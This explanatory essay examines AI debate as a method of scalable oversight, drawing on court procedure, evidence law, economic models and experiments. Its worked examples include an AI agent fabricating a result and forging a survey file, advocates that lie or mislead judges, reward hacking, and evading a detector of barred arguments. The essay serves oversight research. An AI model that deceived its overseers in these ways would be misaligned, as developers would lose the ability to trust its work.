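# Where legal-procedure analogies break down for oversight of superhuman AI advocates

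## How courts and AI debate correspond

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the arguments and decides which side is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* and compared it with legal argument, in which experts explain a matter to judges or jurors who have no training in it. Each AI system is an advocate (a "debater" in technical papers), meaning that it earns reward for convincing the judge of one side.

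### The oversight problem

Developers train current AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score an answer by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code against tests. A research report has no such test, so a person or an AI model has to read it, and the accuracy of the score depends on how well that reader judges the report.

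Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how much a person can help. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them on sight. In the hardest cases, people cannot judge even the finished work because its flaws are too subtle to notice. Researchers call the resulting problem scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) describes it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback when human judges have limited skill and time.

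*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole project in quantitative social science. Good practice forbids computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one, but the person who set the task may never have written that rule down. If the agent did this, a reader of the finished paper would see only the surprising statistic.

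Inaccurate scores let bad work through, and they also teach the system the wrong lessons. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit systematic errors in whatever supplies its reward. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model does the scoring.) The model need not intend to deceive. As *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out, a system that learns only from human approval might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people call best.

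### Adversarial and inquisitorial trials

Courts also have to decide matters that the judge or jury did not witness and may not understand. Legal systems do this in two broad ways. In an adversarial trial, each side investigates and presents its own case to a neutral judge or jury. In an inquisitorial procedure, a neutral magistrate investigates. *Anti-Inquisitorialism* (Sklansky, 2009) quotes the test that Justice Antonin Scalia gave for the US Supreme Court in *McNeil v. Wisconsin* (1991), which says that the judge in an adversarial system does not investigate, but decides on the facts and arguments that the parties bring.

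The French investigating judge shows how the inquisitorial method works in practice. According to Service-Public's *Judicial information (preparatory investigation)*, a French government guide, this judge must investigate every case in the most serious class of offences and must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. The judge can order searches and wiretaps, commission expert analyses and bring witnesses face to face. The judge then either dismisses the case or sends it to a separate court for trial.

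Real legal systems mix adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. Sklansky reports that most Continental scholars describe modern European criminal procedure as "mixed" because nineteenth-century reforms introduced public trials and oral proof. He also reports that even American judges have not settled on what makes a procedure inquisitorial. The labels are most useful for asking who investigates the facts.

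In AI debate, the advocates do the investigating, which makes debate adversarial under Scalia's distinction between adversarial and inquisitorial systems. An inquisitorial supervisor would open the data files and rerun the analysis, but the oversight problem arises because supervisors lack the skill or time to do that.

### One debate, turn by turn

The protocol of Irving and colleagues is a zero-sum game between two advocates. Both see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then picks the advocate that said the most true and useful things.

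Suppose an AI agent has written a 200-page report on a job-training scheme, with its data and code attached, and the question is whether the report contains a fabricated result. The technical papers usually call the advocates Alice and Bob. Alice answers no, and Bob answers yes.

Bob has to say where, and points to page 143, which gives average earnings for 1,200 participants in one region. Bob asserts that nobody collected 500 of those records. Alice replies that the records come from a survey file in the appendix, and quotes the file's name and opening lines. Bob quotes the file's length, 700 rows. Alice answers that the other 500 people belong to a second round of interviews, which the agent merged in later. Bob replies that the archive holds no second file and no line of code loads one, and challenges Alice to quote the file or the line.

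The judge no longer needs to understand labour economics, only to see whether Alice can produce a file. Alice would have won by quoting the file if it existed, but it doesn't, so Bob wins. Alice also can't now call the number a typing error, because under the rules of Irving and colleagues an advocate that changes its argument concedes defeat.

The judge in this example has read perhaps one page of 200. Irving and colleagues justify reading so little by describing all possible arguments and replies as a tree, in which a debate follows a single path. They compare debate to Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end and learn something about who played better. The inference depends on strong players. If Bob had attacked an honest table on page 12, the judge would have missed the fabrication on page 143. It also depends on what Irving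 and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They thought experiments should determine whether the claim holds in a given setting, though later work, including that of Li and colleagues, has proved formal guarantees for particular protocols under stated assumptions.

Advocates can say anything in their own words, so the judge needs some material that they cannot invent, and quotations provide it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people played the advocates and debated a question about a long science-fiction story that they had read and the judge had not. An advocate could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The interface highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were verbatim. On average, one round could reveal at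 most 1.8% of the story.

### Consultancy, the comparison condition

Researchers test whether a second advocate helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate, possibly arguing for a wrong answer, tries to convince the judge. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time and doubled the length limits so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate. They meant this setup to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a single system addresses a person who cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one.

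Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The advocates were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. When GPT-4, then a leading model, replaced them, the difference disappeared. The researchers suggested that the format didn't matter in that case because GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at deceiving or arguing.

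The consultancy baseline drew criticism because ordering the consultant to defend a falsehood makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore used open consultancy, in which the advocate defends whatever answer it has produced. Its version of debate adds a critic that may agree or disagree with that answer. The paper tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. Debate improved how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two.

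Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few, but they explain why debate helped in some and failed in others. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failures, the judges summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony and checked far less often than they did with no critic present. A judge who only listens, like the umpire of the adversarial ideal, may therefore get little from a debate.

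### How a verdict becomes a reward

Debate training usually relies on self-play, in which one model plays both sides. Go programs reached superhuman strength this way. Irving and colleagues saw two advantages for debate: the sides stay evenly matched because they are the same model, and each improvement on one side gives the other a harder opponent to learn from.

In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model played both advocates. As Alice it solved a mathematics problem, and as Bob it wrote a short critique of the solution. A weaker model, the judge, then read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, Alice's turn received a reward of 0.75 and Bob's received 0.25. The training algorithm used both rewards to adjust the model, and the process began again with new problems. The judge was frozen, meaning the researchers never updated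 it while the advocates trained against it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure how well the method worked, not to calculate the debate rewards.

A model served as judge there because people are too slow and too expensive to decide every debate in a training run. Irving and colleagues had already proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most cases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model is an adequate substitute for a human judge.

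Irving and colleagues note that once training ends, the system can state its answer without a debate. The theory is that a model that has learned to expect a capable opponent will give answers that could withstand that opponent's challenges.

### The parts side by side

| In court | In AI debate | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Advocate | Both argue before someone who knows less about the matter. In self-play, one model supplies both advocates. |
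| Court | Judge | The nearest equivalent is a jury, since most debates turn on questions of fact. |
| Evidence | Checkable quotation | Both tie an argument to material that the speaker did not make up. |
| Judgment | Verdict | A judgment settles a dispute between parties. Most verdicts in debate only adjust a model. |

The first row leaves out a difference that Irving and colleagues pointed out. A lawyer argues for the client regardless of the truth, whereas the AI advocates in their proposal choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Many experiments, including the one by Michael and colleagues, assign the sides instead, which makes the advocates more like lawyers than Irving and colleagues intended.

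### Training verdicts and release decisions

The last row covers two kinds of decision. A training verdict is one of a very large number of judgments used as rewards to adjust a model. A release decision is a single judgment on whether to deploy a system or let it take a consequential action.

Buhl and colleagues show how one project could need both. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works on a question for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. Debates on the agent's individual actions supply rewards for continued training. The finished paper gets a stricter test. A version of the model trained as a checker debates questions such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

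Training verdicts and release decisions tolerate error differently. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes in training verdicts to average out, so their concern is systematic ones. They also confine their argument to low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. More exactly, the most harm any one decision can do, multiplied by the delay before the next round of retraining, must be small compared with the total value at stake. A release decision may fail that condition, since a single wrong approval could do the harm before any retraining. Repeating the debate, as with the finished paper, guards against a judge's random mistakes but does little to protect against a systematic error that every repetition shares.

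A release decision resembles a court judgment much more than a training verdict does, because it concerns a single important matter and a company can spend days on it. No developer could hold a hearing that long for each reward in a training run, so a procedure that makes sense for release may be useless in training.

### Three views of the comparison

Some writers want AI oversight to borrow the rules and institutions that constrain advocacy in court, such as evidence rules, professional discipline and appeal. *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law* argues for evidence rules, and Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, pursue a wider programme of using law to align AI systems.

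Sceptics reply that these safeguards do not transfer to AI, because they were made for human lawyers, who argue at human speed and can lose their licences and careers. On this view, an AI advocate could follow every courtroom rule without facing the pressures that make the rules effective.

Others hold that debate needs no legal precedent, because the case for it rests on the game's incentives and on experiments with judges. Li and colleagues, for example, derive their guarantees from the mathematics of the protocol.

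## What courts offer as a model, and why sceptics doubt it transfers

### Evidence rules for AI advocates

The most concrete proposal for borrowing from courts concerns evidence law, the rules on what lawyers may put before a jury. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI argues that these rules grew out of long experience with high-stakes debates, through which courts learned which kinds of argument lead people to wrong conclusions. Developers of AI debate could start from those lessons.

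Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable, and courts admit relevant evidence unless another rule excludes it. Most of evidence law consists of these exceptions, and Rule 403 is the broadest. It lets a court exclude relevant evidence when certain dangers substantially outweigh its probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove the point. The dangers are unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasted time and needless repetition. Because of the word "substantially", courts still admit evidence that is only slightly more misleading than helpful.

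Rule 404, one of the narrower exceptions, generally bars a prosecutor from arguing that a defendant who stole before is the sort of person who steals. An earlier theft may well make a later one more likely, but jurors tend to give it too much weight or to punish the defendant for the earlier offence.

O'Keefe suggests applying such rules either by training advocates not to make the barred arguments or by having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees them. In the debate about the job-training report, Bob might tell the judge that the agent behind the report had invented a figure in an earlier project. Under a version of Rule 404, training would penalise Bob for saying so, or the mediator would delete the passage. US trial judges do something similar when they rule on disputed evidence while the jury is out of the room.

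Either method needs a person or a model that can recognise a barred argument. That is easy enough for a narrow rule, since even a weak model can spot a reference to an earlier project. Rule 403 is much harder to apply because it requires weighing how much an argument proves against how badly it misleads. A mediator who could do this for an advocate with superhuman knowledge would understand the argument better than the judge, so the developers might as well let the mediator decide the debate. Penalties in training may also teach an advocate to phrase a barred argument so that the detector misses it.

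There is also some doubt about whether evidence law aims at truth. O'Keefe says it mostly does, but concedes exceptions. Attorney–client privilege keeps out relevant evidence to protect the relationship between lawyer and client, and spousal privileges do the same for marriages. An AI developer could leave out these privileges. It is more troubling that lawmakers may have misjudged which evidence misleads people. Even if they judged correctly, their rules would reflect the weaknesses of human jurors, and an AI judge may have different ones.

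Developers can test more easily than courts whether barring a type of argument improves a judge's decisions. They could run the same debates with and without that type of argument, on questions with known answers, and compare the judge's accuracy. Developers could then treat rules of evidence as hypotheses about judges' errors and keep only the rules that pass the test.

### The wider programme of legal alignment

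Kolt and colleagues, including O'Keefe, want to borrow much more from law than evidence rules. They propose that AI systems follow the content of legal rules, for instance by refusing to make fraudulent claims in an advertisement even where fraud law doesn't yet apply to AI. When their instructions don't settle a new case, the systems would use methods of legal interpretation. They also suggest that developers treat legal institutions as a blueprint for relations between people and AI systems.

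Debate falls under the blueprint idea. Kolt and colleagues offer agency law as one model, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Such an agent must sometimes ask what their instructions mean, and can delegate duties to a sub-agent only within limits. Another model is company law, which entitles shareholders to certain information about a business they don't run.

Kolt and colleagues' main reason for turning to law is its legitimacy. In a democracy, publicly accountable institutions make the law, whereas private companies write most of the rules that AI systems now follow. Legitimacy is a good reason to take standards of conduct from law, but it has no bearing on whether courtroom procedure leads a poorly informed judge to the truth, and they don't claim that it does. They call legal alignment a lower bound that complements other methods, and they warn that human-centred concepts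 such as intent may not suit AI systems.

### What a judge can learn from silence

Economists have studied whether a decision-maker can rely on people who want to win. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered parties who can hide information but can't fake it. They found that a judge who is well informed about the subject and understands what each party wants may not need a second advocate, because the judge can draw conclusions from what a party leaves out.

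Suppose a company wants a judge to approve its AI system. A laboratory has scored the system's reliability from 0 to 10, with every score equally likely, and has given the company a certificate that it can show or withhold but not alter. The company benefits from the judge believing the score is higher. A trusting judge who sees no certificate assumes the average score of 5, so a company whose system scored 2 withholds the certificate and does better than it should.

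A sceptical judge reasons that any company with a score of 6 or more would have shown its certificate, so the silent companies must have scores from 0 to 5, which average 2.5. But a company with a 3, 4 or 5 would then do better by showing its certificate, which leaves only the scores from 0 to 2, with an average of 1. The company with a 2 then has a reason to show its certificate, and after that so does the company with a 1. The judge ends up treating silence as a score of 0, and no company gains by hiding its score.

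Competition can help a judge who doesn't reason this far. If a rival company holds a copy of the certificate, the applicant will show any score above 5 and the rival will show any score below it, so even the trusting judge learns the truth. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill. This is probably the best support economics gives for debate before a weak judge. But they also found that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge, and that some settings require both competition and scepticism.

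The verdict against Alice in the job-training debate depended on an inference from silence. The judge learned from Bob's challenge that a second survey file was missing. A judge working alone might not have known that the file should exist.

People are less sceptical than the theory requires. In laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what they hadn't seen, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate to help them improve, but point out that a developer may have no such answers to give once a debate system is in use.

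### When parties can fake their evidence

The certificate example would not work if the company could forge certificates. Two economic models allow for such falsification, and in both, interested parties can still provide useful information.

*Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, by Emons and Fluet, models parties who can distort evidence in their own favour, but at a cost. Each party distorts less when both testify than when it testifies alone. The arbiter should hear both if testimony is cheap, one if it costs more, and neither if it is very expensive. A second AI advocate is usually cheap to run, so this result favours debate over consultancy.

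Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* presents a model in which the cost of producing evidence depends on how a party behaved beforehand. A haulage firm that serviced its brakes can cheaply copy the garage's records, while a firm that skipped the service has to pay a forger. The court can therefore learn something from the records even though they could be forged. Sanchirico concludes that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice for a legal system, even where it is available.

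That conclusion is hard to apply to AI. A language model can write a false survey log about as easily as it can copy a real one, so the difference in effort that Sanchirico relies on may almost disappear. If it does, the protocol has to depend on evidence the advocates cannot fake, as in Milgrom and Roberts.

### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral

In the work discussed so far, the parties already had the information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who will gather it, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain and extend their argument. A decision-maker often can't write a contract that pays for good evidence, because outsiders can't verify how good the evidence was. Outsiders can verify the decision, so pay has to depend on that.

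Suppose a city council can raise, cut or keep the budget of a job-training scheme. One investigator could look for proof that the scheme works and for proof that it wastes money. Each search has a one-in-two chance of success, and proof on both sides cancels out, leaving the budget unchanged. The council pays the investigator a bonus if the budget changes. One search gives the investigator a one-in-two chance of the bonus. Doing both searches gives the same chance, because the budget changes only if exactly one succeeds, so the investigator has no financial reason to do the second. The council could offer a bonus for leaving the budget alone, but the investigator could then earn it by doing nothing.

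Now suppose the council hires two partisans and pays each a bonus only if the budget moves in the direction that partisan favours. A partisan who doesn't search earns nothing. One who searches has a one-in-four chance of winning the bonus by finding proof when the opponent finds none. A bonus worth four times the cost of a search therefore just covers the effort, so both partisans search.

The same holds for other probabilities. If each search succeeds with probability x, the second search raises the single investigator's chance of a bonus by x(1 − 2x), whereas a partisan's search raises the partisan's chance by x(1 − x). The partisan's gain is always larger, and the investigator's is negative once x exceeds one half.

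Debate training closely resembles this model because the reward depends on the verdict, not on the quality of the evidence. An AI doesn't resent effort as a person might, but the reasoning still applies to what training reinforces. If a single AI is rewarded for moving the judge in either direction, finding evidence that cancels out its earlier finding lowers its score, so training will discourage it from searching for such evidence. Rewarding an AI for refuting its opponent encourages that search.

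Beniers and colleagues show that timing also matters. When two partisans search at the same time and one finds proof early, the other can only hope to restore the status quo, and will give up unless doing so is also rewarded. Many debate schemes do reward it. For example, if an advocate's reward is proportional to the judge's votes, the advocate gains by moving the judge from near certainty back to doubt.

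Other models give less one-sided results. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000) finds that neither procedure is always better. In its model, an adversarial court compares the most favourable evidence from each side, while an inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample. The parties know more, but the inquisitor is impartial, and which advantage matters more varies from case to case.

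### Experiments with the two procedures

Block and colleagues (2000) compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in a laboratory. In the adversarial version, two parties controlled how the facts were developed and presented, and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties took part only as interested witnesses. One party deserved to lose and held discrediting information.

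When only the party hiding information knew of it, the inquisitorial procedure, in which a referee asks questions, exposed it more often and led to more accurate decisions than the adversarial procedure. When the opponent had a clue about what was hidden, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts.

Block and Parker (2004) used some of the same data to study cases in which the decisive fact never came out. The inquisitorial referees were again more accurate, and the adversarial referees were more likely to split the disputed sum equally.

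Other experiments produced results more favourable to adversarial procedure. Thibaut and colleagues (1972) found that hearing the facts from two opposing presenters reduced the effect of a decision-maker's initial bias. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that competition between two expert witnesses led them to tell the truth and improved decisions.

Block and colleagues' result suggests that the usefulness of AI debate depends on what the opponent can see. A critic who can read the full archive behind a report has plenty of clues. But if the agent did something that left no trace in the archive, the critic is like the uninformed party in the experiment, and the developers may learn more by questioning the agent or inspecting its records themselves.

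### Courts as an imperfect model

Sceptics can point out that many lawyers think trials are a poor way to find the truth. Michael and colleagues, who support AI debate, collected the main complaints. Marvin Frankel, a US federal judge, objected that outcomes depend on the advocates' skill and tricks. He also argued that trials have become so long and costly that defendants often accept plea bargains against their own interests. Jerome Frank, another federal judge, complained that partisan lawyers distort the facts, for instance in how they handle witnesses.

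The law professor Keith Findley wrote that prosecutors in US criminal cases have more money than the defence, along with the help of the police and forensic laboratories and access to the crime scene. Each side can also hold back much of its evidence before trial to catch the other unprepared. In the economic model that Demougin and Deffains present in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at lower social cost, but what each party can spend on investigation depends mainly on its wealth. An inquisitorial system may be better overall because the state controls all the spending.

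Michael and colleagues reply that some of these problems are specific to courts. Using identical models on both sides may remove differences in skill, and a long debate between machines costs far less than a long trial. Surprise evidence is not a problem if both advocates can read the same files.

Findley contrasts adversarial trials with the inquisitorial system, but Michael and colleagues doubt that an AI could fill the inquisitorial role of neutral magistrate. Developers would have to reward the AI for seeking the truth, and they turned to debate because they don't know how to reward that reliably. This is a fair objection to having one powerful AI run the entire inquiry, but it has less force against an inquisitor with a limited role, such as a weaker model that developers already trust to rerun code or search an archive for missing files.

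Frank's complaint about distorted facts is the hardest to answer. Michael and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether weighing two opposing versions of the facts leads to the truth as advocates improve. Frank also thought that judges often reason towards a conclusion they already favour, and a second advocate may do little to help such a judge.

### Missing institutions and missing functions

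Sceptics also point out that a lawyer who is paid to win learns to mislead people without saying anything false. Courts tolerate this because other institutions set limits. The criminal law punishes perjury and forged evidence, judges can hold a lawyer in contempt, and professional bodies can end a career. These threats also encourage good faith where no rule applies. An AI advocate can't go to prison and belongs to no bar association. Sceptics conclude that if developers copy the courtroom contest without the surrounding institutions, rewards for persuasion will turn advocacy into manipulation.

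The conclusion follows only if nothing else can do what the missing institutions did. Whether anything can depends on the kind of misconduct.

Forgery is the most favourable case for debate. Courts deter it by punishing the forgers they catch, but they miss some forgeries. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, highlighted quotations made punishment unnecessary because nobody could pass off an invented passage as a real one. For this narrow purpose, software that verifies quotations is better than a court.

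But a verified quotation proves only that the words appear in the file. In the experiment, the published story settled what happened in it, whereas an AI agent may have written much of the archive behind its report. If the agent in the job-training example had invented a second survey file as well as the earnings figures, Alice could have quoted that file word for word and won. Developers would need records that the agent cannot edit, such as automatic logs of the data it downloaded and the code it ran. Michael and colleagues suggest widening the range of evidence with code interpreters, web links and new experiments.

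Concealment is a second test of the sceptics' inference. Courts limit it by ordering the parties to exchange documents. In debate, an opponent who has read the same material can quote what the other side left out. Michael and colleagues examined about two dozen wrong verdicts each from consultancy and debate. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. None of the debate errors were of that kind, but in 46% of them the honest side had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. An opponent can therefore replace a duty to disclose, but only as far as their skill allows.

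Judges in the experiment also usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. Irving and colleagues had wanted judges to rule against any advocate caught lying, but Michael and colleagues asked theirs only to work out which answer was correct. The norm against lying developed without any professional body, though it was not always reliable. In some debates the dishonest side persuaded the judge that the honest side had lied, and at least one debater on the honest side lied deliberately because it seemed the best way to win. The debaters were also human, and may have had ordinary scruples that AI advocates lack.

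Arguments can also mislead while being accurate in every detail. Software cannot detect these by comparing quotations with their sources. Rule 403 addresses them in court, but it relies on a trial judge who can recognise what is misleading, and in AI debate that task falls to the opponent. The sceptics' inference is strongest here. It fails for forged quotations and is only partly right about concealment, because the opponent partly substitutes for a court order.

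### Resolving disagreements instead of judging them

If rewarding persuasion causes the problem, developers could also make the procedure less adversarial. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposal on mediation, another human practice for settling disputes, in which a third party helps the people involved reach agreement without ruling on who is right.

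They had two strong models independently answer difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, and kept the 620 on which the models disagreed and one was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step where their arguments diverged. After each exchange, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's, and the discussion stopped once they agreed. A much weaker model then read the transcript and chose an answer.

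| What the judge received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. The debate score is low, given that one of the two answers was always right and a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%.

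Jiang and colleagues explain the gap with a simple model of the judge. A debate always ends in disagreement, so its accuracy depends on how well the judge can choose between two answers. A judge who understands nothing will be right half the time. When the models agree, the judge only has to accept their answer, and accuracy depends on how often they agree on the correct answer.

The judge contributed little. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models reached agreement on 607 of 619 questions, and the judge accepted their answer 605 times. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore have come from cases where both models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps. The stronger model in each pair averaged 64.6% on its own, so a supervisor who ignored the discussion and trusted that model would have done slightly better.

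The results also varied between the two pairs of models. For GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 21.3 percentage points. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was only 4.3 points, and the judge did best with separate arguments from the two models. GPT-4o was easily swayed, adopting the other model's answer in 86% of its moves, and in 36% of them it gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. With stronger judges, debate did about 3 points better than disagreement resolution for this pair.

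The experiment used existing models and did not train them under either procedure, so it cannot show how many rounds of reward would change their behaviour. Models might become more pliable if rewarded for agreement, or more manipulative if rewarded for winning.

Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models follow their instructions and reason reliably. They say that a dishonest model would harm debate and disagreement resolution about equally, but their results give some reason to doubt this. In a debate, the model with the correct answer must keep defending it, so the judge at least hears the case for it. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model could persuade a partner as pliable as GPT-4o, and the judge would then have two models backing the wrong answer.

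## The argument that AI debate needs no legal analogy

Some researchers defend AI debate without relying on an analogy to courts. They treat it as a game with fixed rules and ask which advocate wins when both play well. If the rules favour the advocate with the true answer, the defence doesn't depend on whether trials are good at finding the truth. Irving and colleagues mention legal argument, but their main theoretical result comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem.

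### Narrowing a dispute to one entry

Suppose the job-training scheme made 1,024 payments and the question is how much it paid in total. The judge can look up any payment but has no time to add them all up. Every payment was £600 except number 700, which was £500, so the true total is £614,300. Alice claims it is £614,400, and Bob disputes this.

The rules require Alice to state separate totals for the first 512 payments and the last 512 that add up to her original claim. She gives £307,200 for each. Because the overall figure is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, however Alice spreads the error. Bob, who has added up the payments, says the second half is wrong. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and the process repeats.

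| Halvings so far | Payments in dispute | Alice's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | £614,400 | £614,300 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | £307,200 | £307,100 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | £153,600 | £153,500 |
| 3 | 641 to 768 | £76,800 | £76,700 |
| 9 | 699 to 700 | £1,200 | £1,100 |
| 10 | 700 | £600 | £500 |

After ten halvings, Alice has committed to £600 for payment 700. The judge looks it up, finds £500 and rules for Bob, having checked ten additions and read one entry. If Alice's total had been right, Alice could have given correct figures at every step, and Bob would have ended up disputing a payment that the records confirmed. A list of about a million payments would need only twenty halvings.

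Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting the prime numbers below a very large limit. Nobody knows a fast way to get the exact count, but the judge only has to add, subtract and, at the end, test whether one number is prime. The method also works for a long simulation with no random events. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob names the half that contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

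Alice loses in this example because the arithmetic makes the error impossible to hide. No oath or professional body is involved. However, Bob must know which half is wrong, and the judge must read the last entry correctly.

### The 2018 theorem

Complexity theorists classify problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. A polynomial-time procedure takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube, and theorists usually treat such procedures as feasible. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That can be very long, since a computer with just 100 bits of memory can pass through more than 10³⁰ states.

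Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer after a debate with a polynomial number of turns, provided both advocates play optimally. Optimal play means that each advocate always makes the best possible move, even if finding it takes an astronomical amount of computation.

The proof starts with one advocate. The judge can then settle questions of the form "is there an argument x that H accepts?", or ∃x H(q, x), where H is the judge's procedure and q is the question. These questions make up the class NP, in which answers are easy to check once someone has found them. With an opponent, the question becomes whether Alice has an argument x that survives every reply y, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). A chess puzzle has the same structure, because White needs a move that works against every reply. Each further turn adds another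 "there is" or "for every". A textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem takes this form if the number of turns can grow polynomially.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They take the theorem to show that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit what developers can train a system to do.

### Why the theory calls for a second advocate

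Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time checker of the right answer to any PSPACE problem, because the checker can ask random questions that a liar would almost certainly get wrong. This seems to make an opposing debater unnecessary.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain why Shamir's method, which uses only one advocate, doesn't make debate unnecessary. The method needs an exact mathematical definition of the problem, but many tasks that need oversight depend on human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. Theorists represent that judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Shamir's theorem fails for computations that consult an oracle, but debate still works for them. The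 theory therefore has a reason for using two advocates that doesn't depend on the analogy with adversarial trials.

Anyone who relies on the mathematics has to accept that a procedure with only one advocate may sometimes be better. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) constructed single-prover methods for two kinds of problem that involve an oracle. In one, the final answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, so the checker can test a sample of them. In the other, the oracle has a simple algebraic structure. They wanted to avoid debate because it assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them tells the truth.

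### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem assumes that both advocates have unlimited computing power, which no real model has. An honest advocate with limited power might lose because refuting a lie takes too much computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest advocate needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and still wins against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. They called the method doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest advocate and the judge.

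In the basic version, Alice writes out every step of the work, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, but whether a flaw is clear is a matter of opinion. She therefore predicts how people would vote, for instance that three-quarters of raters would see a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the developers ask real raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

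This version allows for disagreement among raters, but tiny errors in thousands of predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. It therefore requires that if no rater probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, so the method saves work only when K is small.

Having to write out every step is also a serious limitation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may solve a problem quickly with rules of thumb learned in training, while a step-by-step argument that people could check might be as long as the training data, which is more than any advocate could write out. Developers would prefer Alice to state only the main steps and expand the ones that Bob challenges, as in the payments example.

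### How little the judge has to read

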